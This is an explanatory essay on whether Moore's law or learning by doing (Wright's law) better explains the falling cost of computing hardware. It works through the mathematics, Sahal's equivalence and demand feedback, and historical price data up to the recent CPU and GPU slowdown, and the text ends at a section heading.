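# Moore's Law and Learning by Doing as Explanations of Progress in Computing Hardware

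## What do Moore's law and learning by doing each say about computing hardware?

Computing hardware means processors, memory chips and the computers built from them. For more than sixty years, it has become cheaper and faster at a roughly exponential rate, or by a similar percentage each year.

Moore's law and learning by doing are competing explanations of this record. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, describes progress as a trend over time. Learning by doing describes it as a result of experience. On this view, manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, so the cost falls as the total number of units ever made rises. The curve relating cost to total production is named after Theodore Paul Wright, an aircraft engineer who published it in 1936, almost thirty years before Moore wrote about chips.

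### Moore's count of components

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of semiconductor that carries many electronic components, mostly transistors, together with their wiring. The technology was only a few years old when Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, tried to forecast its progress in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Extra components on the same piece of silicon share the expense of the silicon and its package, so the cost of each one falls. But a more complex chip is also more likely to be faulty, and past a certain size the waste outweighs the saving. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years. He therefore predicted about 1,000 components per chip by 1970, each at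 a tenth of the 1965 manufacturing cost, and 65,000 per chip by 1975. The evidence was thin, since Moore had drawn the trend line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) found in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had indeed doubled about every year, and he broke the growth down by source. Sixteen doublings, from a single transistor in 1959 to 1975, multiply complexity by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, and finer lines, which let more components fit into the same area, for a factor of 32. Together they make 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation.

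Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. That is roughly consistent with the earlier contribution of larger chips and finer lines alone, which was a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. The two-year figure is what most people now mean by Moore's law. The eighteen-month figure often quoted instead comes from David House, another Intel executive, who was talking about chip performance. Companies came to call the law "the only stable ruler", which Mollick (2006) finds curious, given that Moore had changed the stated rate after just ten years.

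Moore's 1965 and 1975 papers attribute progress to engineering effort and economic incentives rather than to the passage of time. On raising the share of working chips, he wrote in 1965 that "only the engineering effort is needed", and in 1975 that manufacturers could keep reducing defects for as long as the savings justified the effort. His forecast of 1,000-component chips also depended on somebody being able to produce them in moderate quantities. Later writers dropped these reasons and restated the forecast as a law about time.

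### What hardware progress can mean

Moore's 1965 paper forecasts the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 paper charts the number on the most complex chips on the market. The number of components per chip also differs from density, the number in a given area, because a bigger chip can hold more components at the same density.

Buyers have little reason to care about transistor count or density. Price per transistor is closer to what matters to them, and price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is closer still. These measures can improve at different rates. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit of area, so while that holds, operations per dollar can rise faster than transistors per dollar. But transistors that sit idle waiting for data add to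 the count without adding to the work done. A claim that Moore's law has ended can therefore be true of density but false of price-performance in the same year.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared cost models across 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They concede that no single number fully describes a computer, and that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from one once sold individually. They settle for the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, a crude measure that works for beer as well as for chips.

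With cost as the measure, Moore's law becomes a claim that one can make about any technology. The generalised Moore's law is

P = B·exp(−mt)

Here P is the cost of one unit, t is the time in years since some starting date, B is the cost at that date, and m is the rate of decline. The term exp(−mt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −mt, and it shrinks by the same percentage every year. Moore's forecast that cost would fall to one tenth in five years corresponds to an m of about 0.46, or a fall of 37 percent a year. The costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines also fall exponentially, but more slowly, according to Nagy and colleagues. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) covers performance instead of cost and gives a range of 3 to 65 percent a year, depending on the technology. Computing therefore stands out for how fast it improves,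 since exponential improvement is common.

### Wright's aircraft and the experience curve

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation and had begun in 1922 to study how aircraft costs vary with quantity. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* suggests that the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane prompted the work. Wright's 1936 paper, *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, plotted the cost of each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the plot looked like a downward-sloping straight line. Labour per aircraft fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the number built.

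The data were also limited. Mishina notes that one of Wright's cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, adds that Wright found material and overhead costs falling too, and that the total-cost curve changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Colasuonno also reports that Wright's derivation assumed no major changes to the aircraft during production.

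In its usual modern form, Wright's law is

P = B·X^(−w)

P is again the cost of one unit, and X is cumulative production, the number of units made so far. B is now the cost of the first unit, and w is the experience exponent, which sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), whatever X was before. The learning rate is the percentage saved at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−w). An exponent of 0.32 gives 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Ten doublings increase X about a thousandfold and reduce the cost to about 11 percent of its starting value. Each successive doubling takes more production, because it requires as many new units as everyone has made so far.

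Production of Boeing's B-17 bomber illustrates the formula. Mishina reports that an airframe took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. The standard fit gives an exponent of 0.472, or 28 percent fewer hours per doubling, although Mishina warns that this kind of estimate is biased because each month's errors are related to the next month's. The price the government paid fell by only 40 percent, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials make up most of the cost of an aeroplane, and the later ones carried more armament. Labour, cost and price can therefore change at different rates here too, so an exponent for one cannot be used for the others.

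Wright attributed the fall in costs to more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that these reasons match almost point for point the benefits Adam Smith found in the division of labour in a pin factory. This complicates the learning explanation, because Smith's benefits come from scale, from making many pins a day, rather than from having made many in the past. A downward cost curve is compatible with either explanation. Wright's law is only the mathematical relation between cost and cumulative production, while learning by doing is the causal claim that making more of a thing makes it cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use the name "Wright's law" partly to show that they take no position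 on the cause.

The learning curve soon spread beyond aircraft manufacturing. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) told managers that the improvement could be regular enough to predict, and that it held for large groups working on a common task as well as for individuals. By its own later account, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, analysed costs for a major semiconductor manufacturer in 1966 and concluded that a company's unit costs typically fall by 20 to 30 percent in real terms with each doubling of its experience. BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, explained in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm chose the name "experience curve" to distinguish this decline in overall cost from the familiar decline in labour hours.

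Analysts have since fitted the curve to whole industries. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate of solar panels at 20 percent over more than four decades. In 2026, *From Sputnik to Starship* found an exponent of 0.34 for the cost of sending a kilogram into space, or a learning rate of 21 percent per doubling. It defines experience curves to include new processes, changes in market structure and "generational leaps" as well as practice.

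The main difference between the two traditions, according to Basnet and Magee, is that Wright followed a single aircraft design as its builders got better at building it, while Moore compared each new chip with earlier ones. Computing hardware is a succession of new designs, so applying Wright's law to it means assuming that experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next, and adding up the transistors of 1970 and of today as though they were the same product.

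### Time or production

Economists call a quantity exogenous if it is set outside a model and nothing in the model can change it, and endogenous if it is calculated from other quantities in the model. In a model of a heated house, the outdoor temperature is exogenous, since the thermostat does not affect the weather, and the indoor temperature is endogenous.

Under the generalised Moore's law, hardware progress is exogenous. The formula gives the same cost for a given date whether chip makers double their output or halve it. Nagy and colleagues call such progress "inexorable". Under learning by doing, progress is endogenous because it depends on production, which depends on price, since people buy more chips when they are cheaper. This feedback loop is an addition to Wright's formula, which only gives the cost for a given value of X, so forecasting the cost in a particular year requires forecasting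 production first.

Suppose that every chip factory in the world closed for two years. Under a time trend at the rate Moore forecast in 1965, the first chips made after the reopening would cost 60 percent less than the last ones made before the closure. Under Wright's law they would cost the same, because cumulative production would not have changed. Now suppose that a government bought so many chips in a single year that the total ever made doubled. The cost would fall by 20 percent under Wright's law with an exponent of 0.32, while under the time trend it would fall by the usual amount for one year, regardless of the extra chips.

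Few people would defend the time trend literally in the case of the closed factories, but there is a serious idea behind it. Mishina mentions a 1969 proposal to measure experience by elapsed time, because some improvement comes from thinking and doesn't need production to prompt it. Engineers at the closed factories could still experiment and design. Production and elapsed time are also not the only possible measures of experience, since the economist Kenneth Arrow had already tied learning to investment in 1962.

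It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right, because both curves fit the data well when production grows exponentially. Our World in Data calls Moore's observation a special case of Wright's law, but this already assumes that production drives progress.

The answer matters for forecasting artificial intelligence. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, and that steady gains in those fields required exponentially more of it. Under Moore's law, forecasters can extrapolate future computing costs from time alone, while under learning by doing they must also estimate how many chips the world will make. In a 2008 exchange about machines that do the research themselves, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer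 Yudkowsky also asked how much each model has to assume beyond what the data show.

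## Why do both models fit the same history?

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law describe the same curve when cumulative production grows exponentially. This follows from a little algebra, but explaining why production grew exponentially is harder and involves demand.

### Sahal's equivalence

Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that X = A·exp(gt), where A is the total at the starting date. Substituting this into Wright's law, P = B·X^(−w), gives

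P = B·(A·exp(gt))^(−w) = B·A^(−w)·exp(−wgt)

The term B·A^(−w) is a constant, the cost at the starting date. The rest is an exponential fall in time, which is the generalised Moore's law with

m = w·g

If the exponent is 0.32, which cuts cost by 20 percent per doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every year, then g is ln 2, or about 0.693, m is about 0.222, and the price halves every 0.693/0.222 ≈ 3.1 years. A forecaster who had only the dates would report a Moore's law with a halving time of 3.1 years, while one who had only the production totals would report a learning rate of 20 percent, and both models would fit every point in the data.

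Conversely, suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m for reasons unrelated to production, while production happens to grow exponentially at rate g. Cost plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales is then a straight line with slope −m/g. This line looks exactly like a learning curve, even though production did not cause the fall in cost.

Real technologies come close to this pattern. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 datasets, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. They also found that w was close to m/g. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, and the table gives some of their estimates. Both m and g are logarithmic rates, so an m of 0.50 means that cost falls 39 percent a year.

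| Technology | m | g | m/g | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For computing hardware, m/g and the fitted exponent agree to within about 7 percent. The agreement is much weaker for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production growth varied widely from year to year.

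Cumulative production tends to be smooth because each year's output is added to everything made earlier, which dilutes a good or bad year. If output grows steadily at rate g, the total also grows at g. Lafond and colleagues calculate that the variance of growth in the total is approximately the variance of growth in output multiplied by tanh(g/2), a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with g. Measured by standard deviation, a little over half of the fluctuation in output growth should remain in the total at the growth rate of transistors, but only about a quarter at that of beer. Data on chips are therefore better than data on beer for distinguishing the models, though still not ideal.

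Some of the smoothness also comes from the method. Records rarely begin with the first unit produced, so Lafond and colleagues estimate earlier output by assuming it grew at the average rate of the recorded years. For transistors, this adds only about 1.3 times the first recorded year's output. For milk, where output grew by less than 1 percent a year, it adds more than 100 times the first recorded year's output, so the resulting total is almost certain to be smooth.

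*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 fields of technology, found that Sahal's equation also holds when patents replace production and, for integrated circuits, when revenue does. Any quantity that grew exponentially alongside the chip industry will fit a power law well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one cause. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a finding that performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This seems to favour time as the explanation, but a patent count is a poor measure of manufacturing experience, so the finding is weak evidence against Wright's law.

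### Where exponential production comes from

Under learning by doing, exponential production cannot simply be taken for granted, because production itself depends on price. A simple equation for demand closes the loop:

dX/dt = D·exp(ht)·P^(−ε)

The left side is the number of units made per year. D sets the size of the market, and h is the growth of demand from causes other than price, such as rising incomes or new uses for computers. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Replacing P with Wright's law gives

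dX/dt = C·exp(ht)·X^(εw), where C = D·B^(−ε)

The product εw measures the strength of the feedback. One percent more experience lowers the price by w percent, and the lower price raises sales by εw percent.

When εw is below 1, collecting the X terms on one side and integrating gives

X^(1−εw) = (1−εw)·(C/h)·exp(ht) + constant

The constant depends on where the industry started, and the exponential term eventually dwarfs it. From then on cumulative production grows at g = h/(1−εw), and by Sahal's identity the price falls at

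m = wh/(1−εw)

The same result follows without calculus. In steady growth, the price falls at rate wg, and sales grow at h plus ε times that rate. So g = h + εwg, which gives g = h/(1−εw).

With w = 0.32, ε = 1.5 and h = 0.20, or about 20 percent a year, εw is 0.48. Cumulative production then grows at 0.20/0.52 ≈ 0.385 a year, and the price falls at 0.123 a year, halving every 5.6 years. If buyers ignored the price, production would grow only at h and the price would take 10.8 years to halve, so the feedback almost doubles the pace of progress.

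It cannot sustain that pace alone, however. With h set to zero and the other numbers unchanged, production still rises, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The price in year 30 would be about half the price in year 10, and it would not halve again until after year 90. For any εw below 1, a lasting exponential fall in price requires exponential growth in demand from some other source. Learning by doing therefore explains the rate m, which Moore's law takes as given, but only by taking h as given.

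Now suppose there is no learning, and the price falls at 0.123 a year purely with time. Buyers respond as before, so sales grow at 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.123 ≈ 0.385 a year. Fitting Wright's law to the result gives an exponent of 0.123/0.385 ≈ 0.32. All the prices and production figures match the learning case, although the causes are different. Clancy, an economist who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, makes the general point that constant exponential progress produces an apparent learning curve whenever the elasticity of demand is constant. The economist William Nordhaus based a statistical criticism of learning curves on the same feedback.

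### When the feedback is stronger

At εw = 1 the solution changes form. With X₀ as the starting total,

X = X₀·exp[(C/h)·(exp(ht) − 1)]

The growth rate is now itself growing exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If h is zero, the growth rate stays constant, and this is the only case in which learning and demand alone produce an ordinary exponential. But this requires ε, buyers' sensitivity to price, to equal exactly 1/w, the reciprocal of the manufacturers' learning exponent, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

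The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil derived the same mathematics from different assumptions in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He assumed that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Computing power then grows exponentially. If the resources for computation also grow exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential, as it does here when h is positive.

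If εw is greater than 1, production becomes infinite at a finite date. When h is zero, the time left is 1/((εw − 1)·g), where g is the current growth rate. With the transistor estimates in the table and an elasticity of 1.5, this is a little over six years, and a positive h would make it shorter. No industry can produce an infinite amount, so one of the assumptions must fail first. Buyers might run out of uses for more chips, or manufacturers might be unable to build factories fast enough. Kurzweil's appendix also includes equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but he sets them aside because finite matter and energy make infinite knowledge hard to imagine.

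The growth of the transistor industry limits how strong the feedback can have been. Output grew at 0.585 a year while the price fell at 0.498, so unless demand from other causes was shrinking, the elasticity averaged at most about 1.17. This bound holds whatever made the price fall. If learning caused the whole fall, εw was at most about 1, so the industry was just below the threshold. If learning caused only part of the fall, the true w was smaller and the industry was further below it.

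Faster-than-exponential growth appears in longer records. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential rate for all six and found that doubling times had shortened. They could not tell whether the best description was a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, a double exponential, or two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. Strong feedback would produce this acceleration, but so would a time trend that had sped up for another reason.

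### Jovanovic and Rousseau's model

In *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing* (2002), the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau build a similar feedback into a model of the whole economy. They treat the falling price of computers entirely as a by-product of experience and give research no separate role. They accept that progress probably needs research, but argue that experience in the market shows firms which research will be profitable.

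The model makes the simplifying assumptions that all producers learn from the industry's combined output, that competition keeps price equal to cost, and that computers never wear out, so the number in use equals the number ever made. Demand comes from firms, which add computers until the extra output from one more just covers its cost, including the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. Falling prices make computers more attractive but also give firms a reason to wait.

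If output per worker is proportional to computers per worker raised to the power α, these purchases have a long-run demand elasticity of 1/(1−α). The growth of demand from other causes, h, is the growth of the labour force. Putting both into the formula for m gives

m = w(1−α)h/(1−α−w)

which is the model's own result for the long-run fall in the price of computers. The condition that εw be below 1 becomes α + w < 1. In a footnote to an earlier draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001) spell out the alternatives: above 1, the economy could reach infinite output in finite time, and at exactly 1 it can keep growing even with a fixed labour force.

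In American data for 1960 to 1999, the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by about 24 percent a year while cumulative output grew by about 39 percent. The exponent w fitted to these data is 0.62, a learning rate of 35 percent. Dividing the rate of price decline by the growth rate of cumulative output also gives 0.62, as expected from Sahal's identity.

Turning this exponent into a forecast requires values for α and h. In the baseline version, α is 0.21 and labour grows by 2.05 percent a year, including an allowance for better education. The formula implies a long-run price decline of only about 6 percent a year. An adjusted version counts education as capital, which raises α to 0.35 and lowers labour growth to 1.05 percent, so the long-run decline becomes about 14 percent a year.

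Neither is close to the recorded 24 percent. The model attributes the recorded rate to a period of catching up, when the economy had far fewer computers than it would eventually have. The gap closes slowly, halving in about 25 years in the baseline version and 79 in the adjusted one. Jovanovic and Rousseau chose the two remaining parameters to make the predicted number of computers per worker match the data in the first and fortieth years. The model can therefore reproduce decades of rapid progress, but that progress depends on the starting point as well as on learning.

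Jovanovic and Rousseau's long-run forecast is also very sensitive to α. Consumption per person eventually grows by 1.6 percent a year in the baseline and by 7.6 percent in the adjusted version, the figure they highlight. Raising α from 0.35 to 0.37 would give 24 percent, and at 0.38 the formula breaks down. The adjusted α rests on a broad capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to capital when education counts as capital. They note that the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin had set this share at 80 percent in another growth model, to make economies catch up at a realistic speed, but that 80 percent would have pushed α + w above 1 in their own model. They used 67 percent instead, so they avoided infinite growth through their calibration rather than finding in the data that growth stays finite.

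The evidence that learning caused the fall in computer prices is weaker than the good fit suggests. Output is measured as spending on computers divided by the price index, so an index that falls too fast makes output appear to grow too fast. This error helps create the relation between output and price that is taken as evidence of learning. The gap between the growth rate of output and the rate at which prices fell implies that spending rose by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, a 24 percent annual fall in price will produce a learning exponent of about 0.62, whatever caused the fall.

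The paper's model shows that learning by doing could have produced something like Moore's law, but the computer data give little reason to think that it did. Once the computer regression included a time trend, the trend was statistically significant and cumulative output no longer was. After long-run trends were removed, the correlation between actual and predicted prices was 0.94 for motor vehicles and 0.74 for electricity, but only 0.08 for computers. The paper calls all three correlations significant, which is hard to accept for 0.08 in about forty annual observations. It also reports that falls in computer prices came before growth in output, the order one would expect if cheaper computers were raising sales.

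### What evidence could separate them

If time and experience both matter, so that P = B·X^(−w)·exp(−mt), the price falls at the rate m + wg. For the DRAM figures in the table, any combination that satisfies m + 0.634w = 0.446 fits the average trend. Experience could account for all of the decline (w = 0.70, m = 0), half of it (w = 0.35, m = 0.223) or none of it (w = 0, m = 0.446). If g never changed, even perfect data could not distinguish these combinations.

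The two models diverge only when the growth of production changes. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) fitted both laws to the lifespans of satellites, using the number of satellites whose lives had ended as a stand-in for production. That number rose rapidly and then levelled off, and the two fitted curves diverge when extended into the future.

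Small fluctuations in production growth do little to improve estimates of w. In Lafond and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error of a Wright's law forecast, one part comes from uncertainty about w. Compared with perfectly steady growth at the same average rate g, fluctuations multiply that part by g²/(g² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production. For wind turbines the factor is 0.53, so uneven growth cuts this part of the error almost in half. For transistors, whose production grew rapidly but fairly steadily for four decades, the factor is 0.96, a reduction of only 4%.

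The reason production growth changes also matters. If a new manufacturing process makes prices fall faster, buyers respond and production speeds up, so the two move together even without learning. With a constant demand elasticity of 1.5, each extra percentage point of price decline adds 1.5 points to sales growth. Someone who assumed that production drives price would calculate a learning exponent of 1/1.5, or 0.67, but that number would reflect how buyers respond to price. Measuring learning requires production to change for a reason that does not itself affect manufacturing costs. Wartime orders come close to meeting this condition. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites research on military production in the Second World War in which experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

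## Has the pace of hardware progress followed the calendar or the volume of production?

Hardware progress has followed neither a fixed annual rate nor a fixed saving per doubling of production. The price of computation barely changed before 1945 and then fell steeply for about sixty years, after which the decline slowed more for some kinds of chip than for others. Comparing these changes of pace with the growth of production is one way to distinguish Moore's Law from learning by doing.

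### From desk calculators to personal computers

The longest price series runs from 1850 to 2006. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, built it by estimating how fast each of 253 devices could carry out standard calculations and what that cost. The inflation-adjusted price fell by a factor of about seven trillion over that period, but very unevenly.

| Period | Annual fall in the price of computation |
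|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus tested for a change in trend and found that the most likely year for one was 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

Learning by doing does not easily explain the slow era, because production was growing fast. Manufacturers had made about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, a 600-fold rise, or a little over nine doublings. At the 20 percent saving per doubling that Wright found in aircraft, the cost should have fallen by almost 90 percent. The price of computation fell by only about 1 percent a year between the late nineteenth century and the period 1900–1939, or roughly 3.5 percent per doubling.

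This result is weaker than it looks. The price of computation includes the cost of operating the machine, and an adding machine needed a clerk to key in every number. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, the machine let a clerk finish a column of figures in a sixth of the time, but better manufacturing could not lower the clerk's wages. The cost of making the machines may therefore have fallen much faster than the price of computation. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus considers the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

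The break around 1944 is a problem for both models. A time trend fitted to the years before it would not have predicted the progress of the next six decades. Wright's law would not have done so either if an electronic computer counts as one more unit after a million calculators, because the total would hardly have changed. It does better if the count restarts with the first electronic computer, since the early doublings then come quickly. But Nordhaus distinguishes seven stages of computing technology, including relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, and Wright's formula has no rule for deciding which of them should restart the count.

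Postwar progress was slowest in 1975–1985, just as the first personal computers reached the market. That would be an odd time for a slowdown if production experience were driving costs down. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and its exact timing depends on the estimation method.

The learning exponent also depends on whether it is estimated from the price of computation or the price of computers. Nordhaus's price of computation fell more than twice as fast after 1969 as the US government's index of computer prices, partly because a computer contains more than a processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop that sold for $809 contained a processor priced at $218, and the disk drives, case and assembly that made up the rest were probably not getting cheaper at the same rate.

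### Doubling times that shrink

In 2011, Nagy and colleagues reported faster-than-exponential trends, which are a further difficulty for the idea that hardware improves at a constant rate. They fitted curves with a shape parameter, λ. The curve is an ordinary exponential when λ is zero, but when λ is negative the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year, so a λ of −0.1 would shorten it by about 25 days a year. They rejected a constant exponential because their estimates of λ were negative for all six measures. A straight line drawn through such data on a logarithmic chart is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so extending it gives a forecast that is too low.

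A model with two exponentials joined at a break narrowly scored best on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Nagy and colleagues, unlike Nordhaus, do not interpret these breaks as technological revolutions. They warn that allowing one change of trend leaves no grounds for ruling out another.

Wright's law could explain the acceleration if production growth also sped up, but the study did not use production figures. Its data came from a collection published in 2006, too early to include most of the slowdown that followed.

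### The timetable of the chip factories

The cost of a transistor has two parts, which Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes as an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit area of good silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

Each new generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry calls a node, made the smallest feature on a chip about 30 percent narrower and so roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7² = 0.49). Processing got more expensive at each node, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they print chips, and this brought the cost per unit area back down. Over the long run that cost rose only slightly, so each node roughly halved the cost of a transistor. The cost of a transistor therefore falls 21 percent a year with a new node every three years, and 29 percent a year with one every two years.

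New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then about every two years until 2014. Flamm attributes the change to a roadmap that coordinated equipment makers, materials suppliers and chip companies, rather than to a jump in output. After 2014, the time Intel took to reach its next node approached four years. Progress in this period followed the calendar well, but largely because companies planned by it, and the pace changed when their timetable changed.

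The second part of the identity, cost per unit area, has also risen. The industry expected another increase in wafer size around 2012, but it did not happen. According to figures Intel gave investors in 2015, processing cost per unit area rose about 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while the area of a transistor fell to about 4 percent of its earlier size. Together these changes reduced the cost of a transistor to about 11 percent of its 2002 level, a fall of 17 percent a year.

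Companies that buy manufacturing from others fared worse. Several chip designers complained that transistors had become more expensive at the node that entered production around 2012, and the graphics chip makers Nvidia and AMD skipped it, going five years between the nodes they used. The accounts differ partly because designers' costs include fixed costs. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A company that sells more chips can spread this cost over more units, so its average cost falls with volume even without any learning in the factory.

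### Why a price is not a cost

Both models concern cost, but almost all the data are prices, which also include the seller's margin and rise when supply is short. Flamm relates the two with a pass-through rate, the change in price for each dollar of change in production cost. In a perfectly competitive industry with constant returns to scale, the rate is one, so prices change by the same amount as costs. With few sellers, the rate can be higher or lower than one.

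Intel's processors show that prices alone can greatly understate how fast costs are falling. Adjusted for quality, the processors' list prices fell by about 50 percent a year between late 2001 and early 2004, but by only 3 percent a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. Yet Intel's own figures imply that its cost per transistor was still falling by 13 to 19 percent a year after 2010. Flamm concludes that innovation had slowed, or Intel was passing on less of its savings, or both.

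Cost figures can also be unreliable. Intel told investors in 2012 that moving from its 130-nanometre node to its 90-nanometre node had cut the cost of a transistor by 68 percent. In 2015 it put the saving from the same move at 32 percent. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from using the density of transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density. A change of definition can thus change the historical figures by more than the two models usually differ.

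Memory chips are closer to a standard commodity, so their prices should follow costs more closely. DRAM prices fell by more than 40 percent a year between 1974 and 1985. Over the next decade, when trade disputes disrupted the market, they fell by about 25 percent and then 17 percent a year, before falling by 46 percent a year in the late 1990s. The dollar price of Korean DRAM exports fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, but rose by about 2 percent a year from 2011 to 2016. By 2011 three companies made 80 to 90 percent of world sales. Higher margins might partly explain why prices stopped falling, though manufacturers were also having trouble making memory cells smaller.

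Rising prices are hard to reconcile with either model. Wright's law cannot predict a rise in cost, because cumulative production never falls, and neither can the generalised Moore's law when m is positive. Sometimes the cause of a rise is obvious. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Rieber and a co-author describe how hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. The floods reduced manufacturing capacity but not manufacturers' knowledge of how to make drives.

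### A slowdown that depends on the chip

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022, with separate series for central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in most computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. The paper gives its rates in base-10 logarithms. In percentages, the cost of computation fell each year as follows.

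| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The last CPU figure is an average over four benchmarks. The cost of doing single floating-point tasks quickly rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015, perhaps because buyers wanted chips that were good at them, while costs on the other three benchmarks fell by an average of about 9 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of computing as a whole has fallen by 4 to 17 percent a year since 2015, depending on how much of it they assume is done on GPUs.

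Engineers attribute the slowdown in CPUs to the breakdown of Dennard scaling, the relationship by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Until about 2004, it let manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area and run them faster without overheating the chip. Clock speeds stalled after it broke down. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58 percent a year on a standard set of integer tests between 1995 and 2000, but by only 17 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. Extra processing cores helped only with software that could divide its work among them.

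A time trend with a constant rate cannot explain this slowdown in progress. Wright's law with a fixed exponent can, but only if production growth slowed by as much as progress did. With the exponent of 0.85 that earlier work fitted to transistors, a 3 percent annual fall in cost implies that cumulative production was doubling only every 18 years or so, compared with about every 14 months in the data behind that exponent. Such an abrupt slowdown in production growth would be extraordinary, so it is more plausible that the exponent fell, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production lowered cost by less.

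The contrast between CPUs and GPUs seems more favorable to learning by doing, since GPUs found a large new market in machine learning and also improved faster. But people would also have moved their work to GPUs if those chips had become cheaper for reasons unrelated to production volume. The stall in clock speeds also affected GPUs less, because their work already ran in parallel.

The latest evidence comes from transistor counts. In an October 2026 preview of MIT's Processor Database, *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) compared the average number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The database, a public collection of historical data on CPUs and GPUs, was released that November. It grew out of a collection that Koomey and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began about five years earlier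 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The transistor counts are direct evidence against the law in its original form, but they are less informative about cost.

### The AI boom as a test

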